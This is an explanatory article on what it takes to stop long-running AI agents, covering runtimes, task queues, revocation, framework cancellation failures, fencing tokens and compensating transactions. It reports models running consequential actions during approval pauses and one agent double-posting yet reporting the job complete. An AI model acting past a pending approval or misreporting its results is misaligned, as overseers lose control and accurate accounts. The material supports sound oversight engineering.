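# What it takes to stop a distributed AI agent with persistent state

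## What has to be stopped

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. An agent can send an email or place an order itself, whereas a chatbot gives text to a person, who decides what to do with it. Some agents now run for hours or days and leave logins, scheduled jobs, half-finished payments and notes for a later session on other machines. Many of these remain after the program that made them has closed, and some keep working, so an operator who wants to stop the agent has to deal with them too.

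*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a September 2026 Axios article, reports that a company can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many of them, so "there's no single plug to pull." Public discussion tends to picture a switch, but AI companies are layering several measures, from detecting suspicious behaviour to cutting off the resources an agent needs. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called "Agent Kill Switch", but its operator still has to choose between halting one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The product then also blocks the agent's credentials.

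### The parts of a long-running agent

The language model at the centre of an agent receives text and returns text, and then the call ends. Everything else comes from the *agent runtime* (some engineers say "harness"), the software that calls the model, runs its tools and keeps track of its tasks. The runtime works in a loop. It sends the model the instructions and the history so far, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a database search. The runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares the runtime with an operating system and gives it five jobs: loading context, executing tool calls, starting subagents, saving state and recovering from failure. Recovery can make an agent harder to stop, because software written to survive a crash will probably also survive a careless attempt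 to kill it.

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes how engineers at the AI developer Anthropic built Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service. They first put every component into one container, a sealed environment on a server, so the session was lost if the container failed. They then moved the session to a log in separate storage, made the runtime a replaceable process, and gave the code that the model writes its own sandbox. If a runtime crashes now, a new one can start, fetch the log and resume from the last event. If a sandbox dies, the runtime passes the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can ask for another sandbox. This is good engineering, but it also removed a simple way to end a run, which was to kill the container. An operator who now kills only the runtime leaves behind everything a replacement needs to continue.

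*Tools* are functions the model can ask for, and many are thin wrappers around another company's service. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that the agent is just another client program to that service. It therefore needs credentials, and their number grows quickly. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside data and software. The agent authenticates to an MCP server, which authenticates separately to the service behind it, often through custom code. Long tasks can also outlive their first access token (a string that a service accepts as proof of permission), so something has to renew it. For custom tools, Anthropic's service keeps the tokens in a vault, and a proxy fetches them when a tool call needs one. Because the runtime never handles the tokens,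 they are protected from theft, but they also remain in the vault after the runtime dies.

Some of the work is waiting in a *task queue*, a stored list of jobs that a worker program will pick up later. The queue may belong to somebody else. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) specifies an addition to MCP that lets a server answer a tool call with a task ID instead of a result, continue the work on its own side and let the agent check back for the outcome. The server alone determines which calls it handles this way. The extension has no method for listing tasks, because a server often has no safe way to match tasks to callers. A runtime that has lost its task IDs therefore has no standard way to find out what it left running.

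A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, and it may start subagents of its own. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) helps by logging which session started each subagent and how each subagent ended. A *memory store* is a file or database where an agent saves text for later sessions to read. Its contents can change while no session is running. For example, Managed Agents offers a scheduled process called Dreaming that looks for patterns in past sessions and memory stores and revises the memories.

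How much of this is inside the operator's own systems depends on the deployment. A company that writes its own runtime may keep the loop, the queue and the memory on its own servers and use an outside service only for the model. With Managed Agents, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), Anthropic runs both the loop and the sandbox by default. A customer can move the sandbox, along with its code and files, into its own network, but Anthropic still runs the loop. Under any of these arrangements, the payment provider and the mail service are normally outside the operator's systems, as are the tasks their servers have accepted. An operator can cut the power to its own machines, but with systems run by others it can only send a request and read the response.

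### Effects, and what carries them

An *effect* is a change the agent causes outside itself, such as a payment, an email or a deleted file. Each effect has a *commit point*, the moment after which it goes ahead without further permission checks. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) gives the examples of handing over an email for delivery and sending the request that captures a payment.

The commit point can come before anything visible happens. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, uses a slightly different notion, the last point at which anything could still prevent the effect. He notes that this point may come before the service replies and reports completion. An operator can therefore press stop too late while the screen still shows the request as pending.

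A *carrier* is any object that can keep, pass on or use the agent's authority, meaning permission that a service will honour. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists these carriers: tasks, child processes, delegated credentials, queue records, timers, reservations, retry records, and webhooks (addresses that a service contacts when an event occurs).

*Persistent state* is anything an agent stores that outlives the process that wrote it. *Residual state* is the part that remains after a halt and could let the behaviour resume. Carriers and residual state only partly overlap. A scheduled job can be both. A sentence in a memory store is not a carrier, because it authorises nothing, but it can be residual state, because a later session may read it and act on it.

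### A purchasing agent at 14:00

Suppose a company uses an agent to keep its stockrooms supplied. The agent has been running for several days when, at 14:00, the operator tells it to stop. At that moment it has:

- a payment request in flight
- a reorder scheduled for 02:00
- a payment token that it has passed on
- two subagents, one of which it shares with another team
- a note in its memory store saying that the order is unfinished

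Whether this agent has stopped by 14:05 depends on what the operator means by the word.

### Four meanings of "stopped"

The operator may use "stopped" to mean that the process has ended. This is the easiest condition to check because it concerns one program on one machine, and the operator can check it there.

Usually the operator cares more about whether any new effect can occur. Zhu and Wang use *quiescence* to mean that a retired permission can no longer cause any new effect, and they propose a certificate to prove it. Quiescence is independent of whether processes are running. A subagent that serves two teams can keep running for one after the other team's permission has reached quiescence. Conversely, every process can sit idle while a timer can still fire or a prepared payment can still commit. Santos-Grueiro argues that an operator may not need to stop everything. Work already under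 way can safely continue if it can produce only effects the operator would accept, as with a change to shared code that can go through only in the exact version a reviewer approved.

"Stopped" can also mean that past effects have been undone, which is a separate job from preventing new ones. Zhu and Wang exclude rollback from their certificate and treat an effect that committed before the barrier went up as a historical fact. A payment that went through at 13:59 stays paid unless someone arranges a refund. The refund is a new effect that needs a working permission, possibly the one the operator has just withdrawn.

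Stopping an agent can also mean that its behaviour will not return after a restart. Someone could restart the agent with fresh credentials the morning after every old permission has stopped working. The new session would read what earlier sessions left and resume the same work. The behaviour would then return even though quiescence held throughout, since no retired permission caused anything.

The EU's AI Act does not settle which of these a stop function must deliver. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, covers only high-risk systems. It requires that human overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state", but it does not define that phrase. The requirement does not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the main date back from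 August 2026, the National Law Review reported. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Three true reports

By 14:05 the operator may have three messages: cancellation acknowledged, token revoked, process exited. Even if all three are accurate, further effects may still be possible.

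*Cancellation* is a request that a running task end, and the acknowledgement confirms little more than that the request arrived. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification, a server must acknowledge a valid cancellation request but has no obligation to stop the work. The task's status may stay at "working" afterwards, and the task may even complete normally. The client may delete its own records of the task as soon as it has sent the request, so the outcome may never reach it. Zhu and Wang defend this design as unavoidable for remote work that may already have passed an irreversible point. The weakness also exists beyond remote servers. Khan tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none of them fully honoured its own pause, cancel and timeout controls.

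*Revocation* withdraws a credential or permission before it would expire. Once it takes effect, the service refuses later uses of the named token. It may not stop a second token derived from the first, a service that has stored its earlier approval, or a job that has already passed its permission check. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated the last of these in Kafka, a system that programs use to pass messages to one another. The experiment paused a write request just after Kafka had authorised it, deleted the permission, and waited until every server in the test group had applied the deletion and correctly reported that the permission was gone. The paused request could still write its data.

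A process exit shows only that one observed process has terminated. By then, the agent's authority may already have moved into a remote task, a queue or a provider's records. Combining the three reports does not help much, because they all describe the place where the work started.

Zhu and Wang use a small counterexample to show that work can continue after the local process exits. A remote worker program has permission from two independent sources, A and B. Before the shutdown, work under A puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives a successful response to its cancellation request, revokes A's token and sees the local process exit. But the message is still in the queue, so the worker can pick it up and turn the reservation into a real effect.

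According to Zhu and Wang, a sound stop has to close every path that depends on A, and it can let the worker continue only after a fresh decision that B's permission is sufficient without A's. Shutting down everything that A's permission ever reached, including the worker, would also cut off B, whose permission is still valid and who never asked for a stop. But if the worker were left alone, it could go on using A's authority while appearing to work for B.

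## Cancelling work that is running

Zhu and Wang's counterexample relied on a remote worker, but work can also outlive a stop on a single machine. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a test of Crewroom, a desktop agent runtime that Joshi built. Joshi had it run a 30-second command and pressed Ctrl-C partway through. The runtime immediately gave the result as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The runtime waited for the command to finish, then exited with the code that normally means success. This happened in all three trials. When Joshi killed the runtime itself, the command stopped too, again in all three trials.

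### How a stop request travels

Ctrl-C sends the runtime a signal, which carries no explanation. A stop button can send a message that names whoever pressed it. Either way, the runtime acts on the request only when its code next checks for one. A runtime that checks once per step can start another tool after the request arrives. Joshi writes that checking before every tool call and every request to the model prevents this. The runtime also has to withdraw any approval prompt still on the screen, because someone could otherwise click "Allow" and start the step after the request to stop.

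A tool that is already running is harder to stop. The runtime can give it a cancellation token, an object that the tool's code can check to see whether someone has asked it to stop. *Agentao* does this, but only for tools that support tokens. It also logs an end event for each cancelled call, so that no call seems to run forever. If a tool never checks for cancellation, it may still be running after its end event is logged. When the tool is a separate program, such as a shell command, the runtime can kill it and any programs it started, but partial work is lost.

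The outside service that the tool calls will usually complete a payment that has passed its commit point, even if nothing is still waiting for the reply.

The runtime must also record a result that the model will read if the session continues. Crewroom's result, "aborted before completion", was false, and a model that read it might reasonably run the command again.

### Why some tools can be interrupted

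Most agent frameworks use an event loop, a scheduler that runs many tasks on one thread by switching between them whenever one has to wait. In Python, a task written for the loop is a *coroutine*, a function that can pause at marked points, for instance to wait for a network reply, and continue later. When the coroutine pauses, the loop has control and can cancel it by resuming it with an error instead of the reply. Unless the code catches the error, the function ends there.

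Many tools are ordinary blocking functions, which occupy their thread until they finish. A framework typically runs such a tool on a separate worker thread so that the tool doesn't freeze the event loop, and the loop holds a placeholder for the result. Cancelling the placeholder frees the caller, but the thread keeps running because it has no pause point where the loop could deliver an error. Python has no safe way to kill a single thread, because the thread might be holding a lock or be halfway through changing data that other threads use. An operator can kill the whole process, which ends every thread in it.

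JavaScript code waits for results through *promises*, objects that stand for a value expected later. A promise has no cancel operation. The caller can send an abort signal, and code written to listen for it can stop early, but other code runs to the end.

Whether a tool stops therefore depends on its programming language and how its developer wrote it. An operator can't tell either of these from the stop button.

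### Six frameworks under test

Khan measured the consequences in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. He began by writing down what an operator would expect of their stop controls, in four clauses:

- No effect covered by an approval step happens between the pause and the decision.
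- A rejected effect never happens.
- Each effect happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- After the caller sees that a run was cancelled or timed out, no further effect from it lands.

None of the frameworks guarantees all this in a formal specification. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch between what operators assume and what they get, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide which are bugs. The operators' assumption is fair, though. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution", which sounds as if the whole run pauses.

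Each of his probes is a tiny workflow made of plain functions, with no language model. An "effect" is a line added to a log, so he can see exactly when each effect happened and how many times. He decided what would count as a failure before running each probe. This design makes the results repeatable, and every verdict was the same in at least three separate environments. However, the probes can show only that a failure exists, not how often it happens in practice.

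| Framework | Cancel a tool on a worker thread | Cancel an asynchronous tool | Deadline passes | Resume after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | effect lands late | stops | effect lands late | effect happens twice |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | effect lands late | no result | no late effect | effect happens once |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | effect lands late | stops | effect lands late | effect happens once |
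| OpenAI Agents SDK | effect lands late | stops | asynchronous tool stops; timeout on a blocking tool not allowed | effect happens once |
| CrewAI | effect lands late | no result | caller waits past the deadline and the effect lands | no result |
| LangGraph.js | does not apply | effect lands late | effect lands late | effect happens twice |

A *cancellation orphan* is an effect that occurs after the caller has seen the cancellation. All five Python frameworks produced one when the tool ran on a worker thread. Three of them stopped the same logic cleanly when Khan wrote it as a coroutine, as expected from how Python's event loop works. In LangGraph.js, even fully asynchronous code produced an orphan, with the effect occurring after the framework had acknowledged the abort signal.

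A *timeout zombie* is the same failure triggered by a deadline instead of a person. The caller gets a timeout report, but the effect happens anyway. Khan had to set the deadline in Python for LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework because the releases he tested had no built-in run timeout. OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error before the agent runs if a developer tries to put its built-in timeout on a blocking tool, because it could not enforce that timeout. CrewAI also avoids a false report, but less usefully, because it reports the timeout only after the late work has finished.

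Double execution results from how a framework resumes interrupted work. Both versions of LangGraph run the interrupted step again from its start. If that step made a payment and then asked for approval of something else, resuming after the approval makes the payment again. Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK avoid this by storing finished results in the data they resume from, and LlamaIndex Workflows avoids it by restoring its progress through the steps. LangGraph's documentation warns about the rerun, so a developer who has read it can move the payment after the approval.

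Users have encountered some of these failures outside the laboratory. Khan found 13 direct reports in public issue trackers, two of them about cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. These reports don't show how often the failures occur. Khan ranks orphans and zombies as less severe than failed approvals, because each typically lets through only the one effect already in progress.

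### When the stop is an approval step

An approval step is also a stop control, because it pauses work until a person decides. In the five frameworks that can ask before acting, the pause held back only the branch that requested approval. If an agent starts two actions in the same step and only one needs approval, the other goes ahead while the person is still deciding, so rejecting the request comes too late to stop it. This comparison excludes CrewAI because it asks for human review only after the tool has run.

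To check that he had not picked unlucky examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval step. All 577 effects in the same step as the approval request happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. The pause stops LangGraph from scheduling the next step but does not stop the current one.

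He then let real models choose the actions, in a workflow that put the approval request and the consequential action on parallel branches. The consequential action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's model had none. Whenever a model requested the two actions together, the consequential one went ahead, so the differences came entirely from how often each model did this.

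Khan had chosen three tasks likely to produce that pattern, and it was much rarer on ordinary ones. In customer-service episodes from τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers, GPT-4o and Claude tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. GPT-4o requested several changes at once in 9 of the 52 batches that contained any changes, and Claude never did. All of these models are older than today's leading ones, so current rates may be higher or lower. The framework's part in the failure does not depend on the model, and an operator who relies on the model to make changes one at a time has no control that enforces this.

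### What a durable-execution engine fixes

One remedy is to run the agent on software designed for long jobs. Temporal, a widely used example, is a *durable-execution engine*, which records a job's progress so that another machine can take over after a crash. Developers put actions that involve outside systems into functions called activities, and Temporal saves each result in a journal. After a crash, a new worker program reruns the job's code from the beginning but reads the saved results of finished activities instead of repeating them.

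Khan ran his tests on Temporal with automatic retries turned off, so that retries could not themselves cause failures. The journal prevented double execution by design. He shut down a worker while it was waiting for an approval, delivered the approval, and let a fresh worker replay the whole history. The earlier effect happened only once.

The other failures remained. An action on a parallel branch went ahead during the approval wait, though Temporal's documentation never implies that the wait would stop it. An activity that overran its deadline still took effect after the caller had received the timeout, and Temporal's log recorded the late completion.

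In Temporal, the only documented way for a running activity to receive a cancellation is through *heartbeats*, short messages the activity sends to show it is alive. A blocking activity without heartbeats carried out its action even after the caller had seen the cancellation, but the same activity with heartbeats detected the cancellation and did not act. A team that moves its agent to Temporal therefore still has to write every long-running tool so that it checks for cancellation before it acts.

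### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that when a framework's approval step pauses only one branch, the framework can either run effects one at a time, which gives up the speed of parallel work, or let some go ahead despite the pause. To avoid both, it needs a component outside the step's own schedule that must admit each effect. He built one, SoundGate, as a separate process that works with all six frameworks.

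Before a tool acts, a small wrapper around it sends SoundGate the run's ID, a key that names the effect (such as the refund for a particular order) and whether a person must approve it. SoundGate refuses if someone has cancelled the run, if it has already released an effect with that key in the same run or if a person has rejected the effect. Otherwise it holds the effect if a person still has to decide, and releases it if not. The wrapper makes the outside call only after a release. A worker thread that survives a cancellation can go on computing, but SoundGate refuses its requests to act. If the wrapper can't reach SoundGate, it doesn't make the call.

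When every effect went through the gate, Khan reproduced none of the failures in any of the six frameworks, and the 1,200 live runs produced no leaks. The delay was small, with a median of about 53 microseconds per request on a single workstation. In a trial on 20 τ-bench episodes lasting over half a minute each, the gate added roughly a millisecond per change and released all 20 legitimate changes. Saving each decision to disk, so that it survives a restart, raises the median to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. Checking the gate's logic exposed two bugs, since fixed, one of which could have made the gate release the same effect twice.

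All of this holds only if every effect goes through the gate. The wrapper is 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to find and wrap every tool in the codebase that can change something. If they miss one, it runs without the gate's approval and without warning. Khan's stronger option is to have the operating system block the tool's process from every network address except the gate's, so that a missed tool fails with an error. File writes and shared memory need separate restrictions.

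With that option, the tool can reach only the gate, so it cannot call a payment provider even after a release. Khan's design relies on the tool making that call itself. His network-confined tests had no outside service to call, so they did not address this problem. A real deployment would presumably need a proxy next to the gate to forward approved requests.

A short gap also remains between release and action. A thread could receive its release at 13:59:59, stall, and send the payment after the operator has pressed stop at 14:00. Santos-Grueiro's Kafka experiment exploited the same kind of gap, between a permission check and the write it allowed. Only a check at the receiving service can close the gap. One such check is a *fence*, a rule that rejects every request that arrives after its permission has been retired.

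### Cutting off the model

Another way to stop an agent is to cut off its access to its model while leaving its tools in place. The security company CrowdStrike launched a product for this, the AI Kill Switch, in November 2026. In the summary of its launch post, CrowdStrike (2026) promises "quick control over AI model access" and a foundation for coordinated agent containment. On a release page, CrowdStrike (2026) goes further, saying that the switch "terminates malicious agents in real time" and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organisation.

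News coverage of the launch fits the narrower description better. *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the feature can block access through an AI gateway, a proxy that carries a company's requests to its models. Controls across devices, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers were still in development. *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026) adds that the switch does not delete the agent's code, and that a person decides when to cut and restore access.

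Cutting off access to the model stops the runtime's loop from getting its next instruction. This prevents new decisions by the agent and by any subagent that uses the same gateway, even if the operator doesn't know what the agent was about to do. It does not affect anything the model has already requested. A tool on a worker thread can finish its work without another reply from the model, and a scheduled job with a fixed action can run without one.

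A runtime may also treat the block as an ordinary outage. Some runtimes switch to a backup model when the usual one fails, and if requests to the backup don't pass through the gateway, the agent can carry on. Even when the block works, it may stop the agent halfway through an order, which the agent itself can then no longer cancel. Killing the process as well would end its local threads but could not recall a request that had already left the machine.

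### The payment at 14:00

When the operator presses stop, the purchasing agent's screen shows a payment as pending. How much the stop can do depends on how far the payment has progressed.

If cancellation arrives after the model has issued the payment call but before the tool starts, a runtime that checks for cancellation before every tool call will not run the tool. Cutting off the model at that point would not prevent the payment, because the runtime already has the call.

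Suppose instead that the tool is on a worker thread, still preparing the request. The runtime can report a successful cancellation at 14:00:00 and the thread can send the payment two seconds later. A tool written as a coroutine would probably stop at its next pause. SoundGate would stop either version, as long as the tool had not yet received its release.

In the example, however, the tool has already sent the request, which took it past its commit point. Khan states that no such gate can stop a released payment that is awaiting its reply. Cancelling the tool now would only discard that reply, the one message from which the operator could have learned whether the payment succeeded. It is better to let the tool wait for the reply while blocking everything else.

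For some payments, the provider first reserves the money and later captures it. If only the reservation has gone through by 14:00, the gate can still refuse the capture. The reservation then stands until someone releases it or it expires.

If the reply never comes, the operator has to look the payment up in the provider's records. Until then, the agent's history should carry the entry Joshi recommends for calls that a crash cuts off, "outcome unknown, check before repeating". This wording matters if anyone restarts the agent, because SoundGate recognises duplicates only within a single run. It would release the same payment again in a new run, and the company would pay twice unless the provider could recognise the repeat.

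## Queued, scheduled and retried tasks

Unlike the 14:00 payment, which a running tool was carrying out, the reorder set for 02:00 is only an entry in a scheduler. An operator can kill every process the agent owns without changing that entry.

### What sets off waiting work

A *cron entry* is a line that tells a server to run a program at a set time. A queue message waits for a free worker program. A retry record holds a failed request until a program sends it again, and a webhook fires when something happens at another company, such as a supplier dispatching an order. A reservation waits at the provider for someone to capture it. Once another provider has accepted a task, that provider's servers do the work without further action on the agent's side.

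Killing the runtime removes only the timers that existed solely in its memory. To find the others, the operator can start with the agent's history, which records the tool calls that created them.

A webhook can also restart an agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out how agents from different vendors pass tasks to one another. A client can register a web address where the remote agent posts updates on a task. The registration lasts until the task completes or someone deletes it. If the operator's software starts a new session whenever an update arrives, a task accepted before the operator stopped the agent can restart it. Deleting the registration stops the updates but leaves the remote task running.

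### How killing a worker reruns its task

Many queues offer *at-least-once delivery*, which means that a message will reach a worker once or more, with no promise of exactly once. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, a guide to the queue service of Amazon's cloud business, describes how this works:

1. A worker asks for a message. SQS hands it over and hides it from other workers, by default for 30 seconds.
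2. The worker does the job and deletes the message.
3. If the 30 seconds pass without a deletion, SQS makes the message visible again and another worker can take it.

SQS makes a message available again whether the worker crashed, lost its connection or was killed by an operator, because it cannot distinguish these cases. A company wants this after a crash, but not after it has deliberately stopped the worker.

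Suppose the message is an instruction to order 40 boxes of gloves. A worker takes it at 14:00:00, and the supplier accepts the order at 14:00:10. The operator kills the worker at 14:00:12, before it can delete the message. At 14:00:30 the message reappears, another worker takes it, and the supplier accepts a second order at 14:00:40. The operator kills that worker too, and a third takes the message at 14:01:00.

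A company can limit how many times workers may receive a message, which also limits the number of repeats. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* explains that once a message exceeds this limit, SQS moves it to a *dead-letter queue*, a separate queue for messages that keep failing. With a limit of five, the last worker takes the message at 14:02:00 and orders at 14:02:10. The supplier has then accepted five orders, for a total of 200 boxes. If the operator had left the first worker alone for a few more seconds, the supplier would have accepted one order for 40 boxes. The example assumes that a free worker is always ready and that the supplier does not recognise repeats.

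A graceful shutdown can make the rerun happen sooner. AWS advises setting a message's hidden period to zero when a worker decides not to process it. If a worker does this when told to exit, another worker can take the job immediately.

In SQS, a worker with a slow job can extend the time its message stays hidden, up to 12 hours after receiving it. If the worker dies, the message may stay hidden for hours and then return to the queue. SQS reports hidden messages separately, as "in flight", so an operator needs both the visible and in-flight counts to tell whether the queue is empty.

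To stop the task itself, the operator has to stop every worker from taking messages and then delete the message or move it somewhere no worker reads. The dead-letter queue is a poor place to leave it, because that queue has a function for moving messages back to be retried.

### Leases and fencing tokens

The hidden period is a kind of *lease*, an exclusive right that expires by itself. Without the expiry, a crashed worker would hold its message forever. But a lease can also expire while its holder is still working slowly. If the supplier takes 40 seconds to answer, the message reappears after 30, and a second worker orders the same gloves even though no one killed the first.

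*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes the general problem. A program gets a lease on a file and then pauses, perhaps while its language runtime clears unused memory. During the pause, the lease expires and another program gets the lease and writes to the file. The first program then resumes as if no time had passed and overwrites the newer data. The HBase database once had this bug. Checking the lease just before writing does not help, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. A network delay can also make a write arrive after the lease has expired. In one incident at GitHub, data packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

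Kleppmann's remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that rises each time the lock service grants the lease. The paused program holds 33 and its successor holds 34. Each sends its number with every write, and the storage service records the highest number it has processed. After processing a write with 34, it rejects any write with 33.

If the storage service skips that comparison, the late write succeeds as before, even if the lock service issued the numbers correctly. Such writes can happen without any unusual delay. When Jepsen, a project that tests databases for consistency errors, examined the coordination service etcd, it found that several processes could hold the same lock even in a healthy cluster with perfectly synchronised clocks. etcd's documentation now includes a small demonstration of the problem and the token check that solves it.

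A stopped agent normally has no successor. If nothing ever writes with token 34, the receiving service will keep accepting writes with token 33. An operator who wants to stop the agent therefore also has to raise the minimum token directly at the service, so that it rejects token 33.

Zhu and Wang tested this distinction in a small scripted suite with no real outside providers. An effect scheduled before the stop still went through in two runs where the controller only requested cancellation, and in one where it retired the permission in its own records but put no fence at the receiving service. The service refused the effect in two runs with the fence.

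A fence can also leave work half done because, as Jepsen notes, tokens do not make a series of changes all-or-nothing. If a worker loses its lease after updating the stock record but before ordering the gloves, the record will include gloves that were never ordered.

A company can add a token check to its own database but not to a supplier's ordering system. It usually has to ask for a cancellation once someone else has accepted the work.

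### What MCP and A2A promise

| | MCP Tasks | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| What the server must do with a cancellation | acknowledge it | attempt it |
| What the reply contains | an empty acknowledgement | the task with its updated status |
| Guarantee that the work stops | none | none |
| Way to find tasks whose IDs are lost | none | a list of the tasks the caller may see |

The A2A Protocol specification calls for servers to make more effort to cancel a task than MCP does, but it states that "success is not guaranteed", because the task may already have finished or reached a stage where the server cannot cancel it.

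The acknowledgement under the Model Context Protocol is empty, so a client gets the outcome only if it keeps checking the task's status. The specification doesn't require this, so an operator trying to stop an agent should make the client keep checking. Chang and McCaffrey recommend that clients save task IDs to durable storage so they can resume these checks after a crash. An operator can use the same IDs to check on tasks after killing the runtime.

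Some replies are less conclusive than they look. In both protocols, "task not found" can mean that the task finished and the server later deleted its record. An A2A server can also reply that a task is not cancellable, which can mean that the task has already completed. According to Google Cloud's reference page for its A2A cancel method, developers should expect no further updates on the task if cancellation is supported. But a lack of updates doesn't prove that the task has stopped, because it could still be running with its updates switched off.

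A2A's task list is useful after a crash, but the server shows it only to a caller who can still log in. An operator should therefore fetch the list and send the cancellations before revoking the login, or keep a separate login for this purpose.

### When the outcome is unknown

A request that times out may never have arrived, may still be on its way, or may have succeeded with only the reply lost. The agent receives the same error in all three cases. An explicit error can be just as uninformative. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an HTTP error alone does not prove that nothing happened.

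An agent that checks whether a timed-out request took effect before retrying it can still perform the action twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) gives an example from a test with deliberate faults. Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn, and its request timed out. The agent listed the existing posts, then published again. The original request took effect late, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the job as completed.

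The check had shown only that the post was not there yet. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if the service guarantees to recognise repeats or there is proof that the original request did not run. A fence can help supply that proof. If the service checks permission at the commit point, then once it rejects everything sent under the old permission, a request that has not already taken effect never will.

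Stopping an agent does not settle whether a request it has already sent succeeded. Zhou and Zhang observe in their November 2026 survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that withdrawing permission blocks a retry but leaves this question open. They recommend keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authorisation behind it until the service can confirm what happened. For a purchase, the company should count the item as possibly bought. Otherwise the next agent will find unspent budget and buy the item again.

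### Idempotency keys

An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Ordering gloves is not, but a service can make it so by accepting an *idempotency key*, a label that the caller attaches to a request and reuses for every retry. The service stores the key and does not repeat the order if it receives the same key again. In another run from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Claude Opus 5.5 attached a key to a post on Mastodon. That request also timed out, but the agent could retry without checking whether the first attempt had worked, and only one post appeared.

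The service must be able to recognise repeated requests. If it doesn't support idempotency keys, the runtime can't make up for that by keeping careful records of its own requests. The runtime can check before each retry, but that still leaves the gap that led to the problem with the LinkedIn post.

The caller also has to produce the same key each time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the request:

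*key = hash(agent ID, action type, payload, time bucket)*

The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is the time rounded to some interval. A hash turns these inputs into a short code, and the same inputs always give the same code. The runtime therefore doesn't need to store keys, but any change in the inputs produces a new one. If the buckets are an hour long, a request sent at 14:59 and repeated at 15:01 gets two different keys. A request also gets a new key if a replacement agent with a new ID repeats it.

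Letting the model choose the key is also risky. Liu and colleagues showed OpenAI models a valid key and an extra one, and varied only the extra key's description. When the description was "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When it was "Candidate recovery key", Luna did so in only 10 of 40. Two other versions, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The tasks were synthetic, so the rates may not carry over to real work, but if the runtime attaches the key itself, the model doesn't have to choose.

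For an operator, the main limit of a key is that it prevents only repeats. The key for the 02:00 reorder will not stop that task from running for the first time.

### Compensating transactions

A *compensating transaction* may reverse an effect that has already happened. The idea comes from *sagas*, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adapts to agents. A saga splits a long job into small steps and pairs each step with an operation that undoes it. For the gloves, the steps might be reserving the money, placing the order and booking a courier. If the courier booking fails, the system cancels the order and releases the money.

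Each of these reversals is itself an operation that can fail. Some effects, such as an email that someone has already read, cannot be reversed. If the runtime held the only list of completed steps, killing it during a halt also destroys the information needed to undo them.

Researchers disagree about who may carry out the reversal. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) grants permission in advance: a policy that allows a purchase also allows its cancellation if the conditions for the purchase no longer hold. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorisation for every compensating action. The separate rule seems better suited to an emergency stop, because an agent with standing permission to reverse its actions is still permitted to act. However, it requires a person with a working login to be available to approve or make the refund.

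*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. The usual alternative is to stop and log an error, which *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) criticises because it leaves the user to deal with a half-finished job. For steps that nobody can reverse, the paper proposes that the system ask the user to decide.

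### When the agent changes its plan

Idempotency keys and sagas were designed for programs that repeat themselves, such as one that resends an identical order after a timeout. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent's model, given the same error, may alter the details, split the request or switch to another tool. The service then cannot recognise the new request as a retry. Restoring an agent from a saved state carries the same risk, since the model may write a slightly different request the second time.

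Suppose the order for 40 boxes times out after the supplier has accepted it. The agent concludes that the supplier is having trouble and orders 20 boxes from it and 20 from a competitor. Both new orders are legitimate, have new keys and fall within the agent's spending limit. Every key works as designed, but the company receives 80 boxes.

The saga doesn't work much better. It has reversals for the two orders the agent knows about, but the runtime may not have the order number it needs to cancel the one that timed out. If the runtime cancels the two known orders and reports that everything has been undone, 40 boxes will still arrive.

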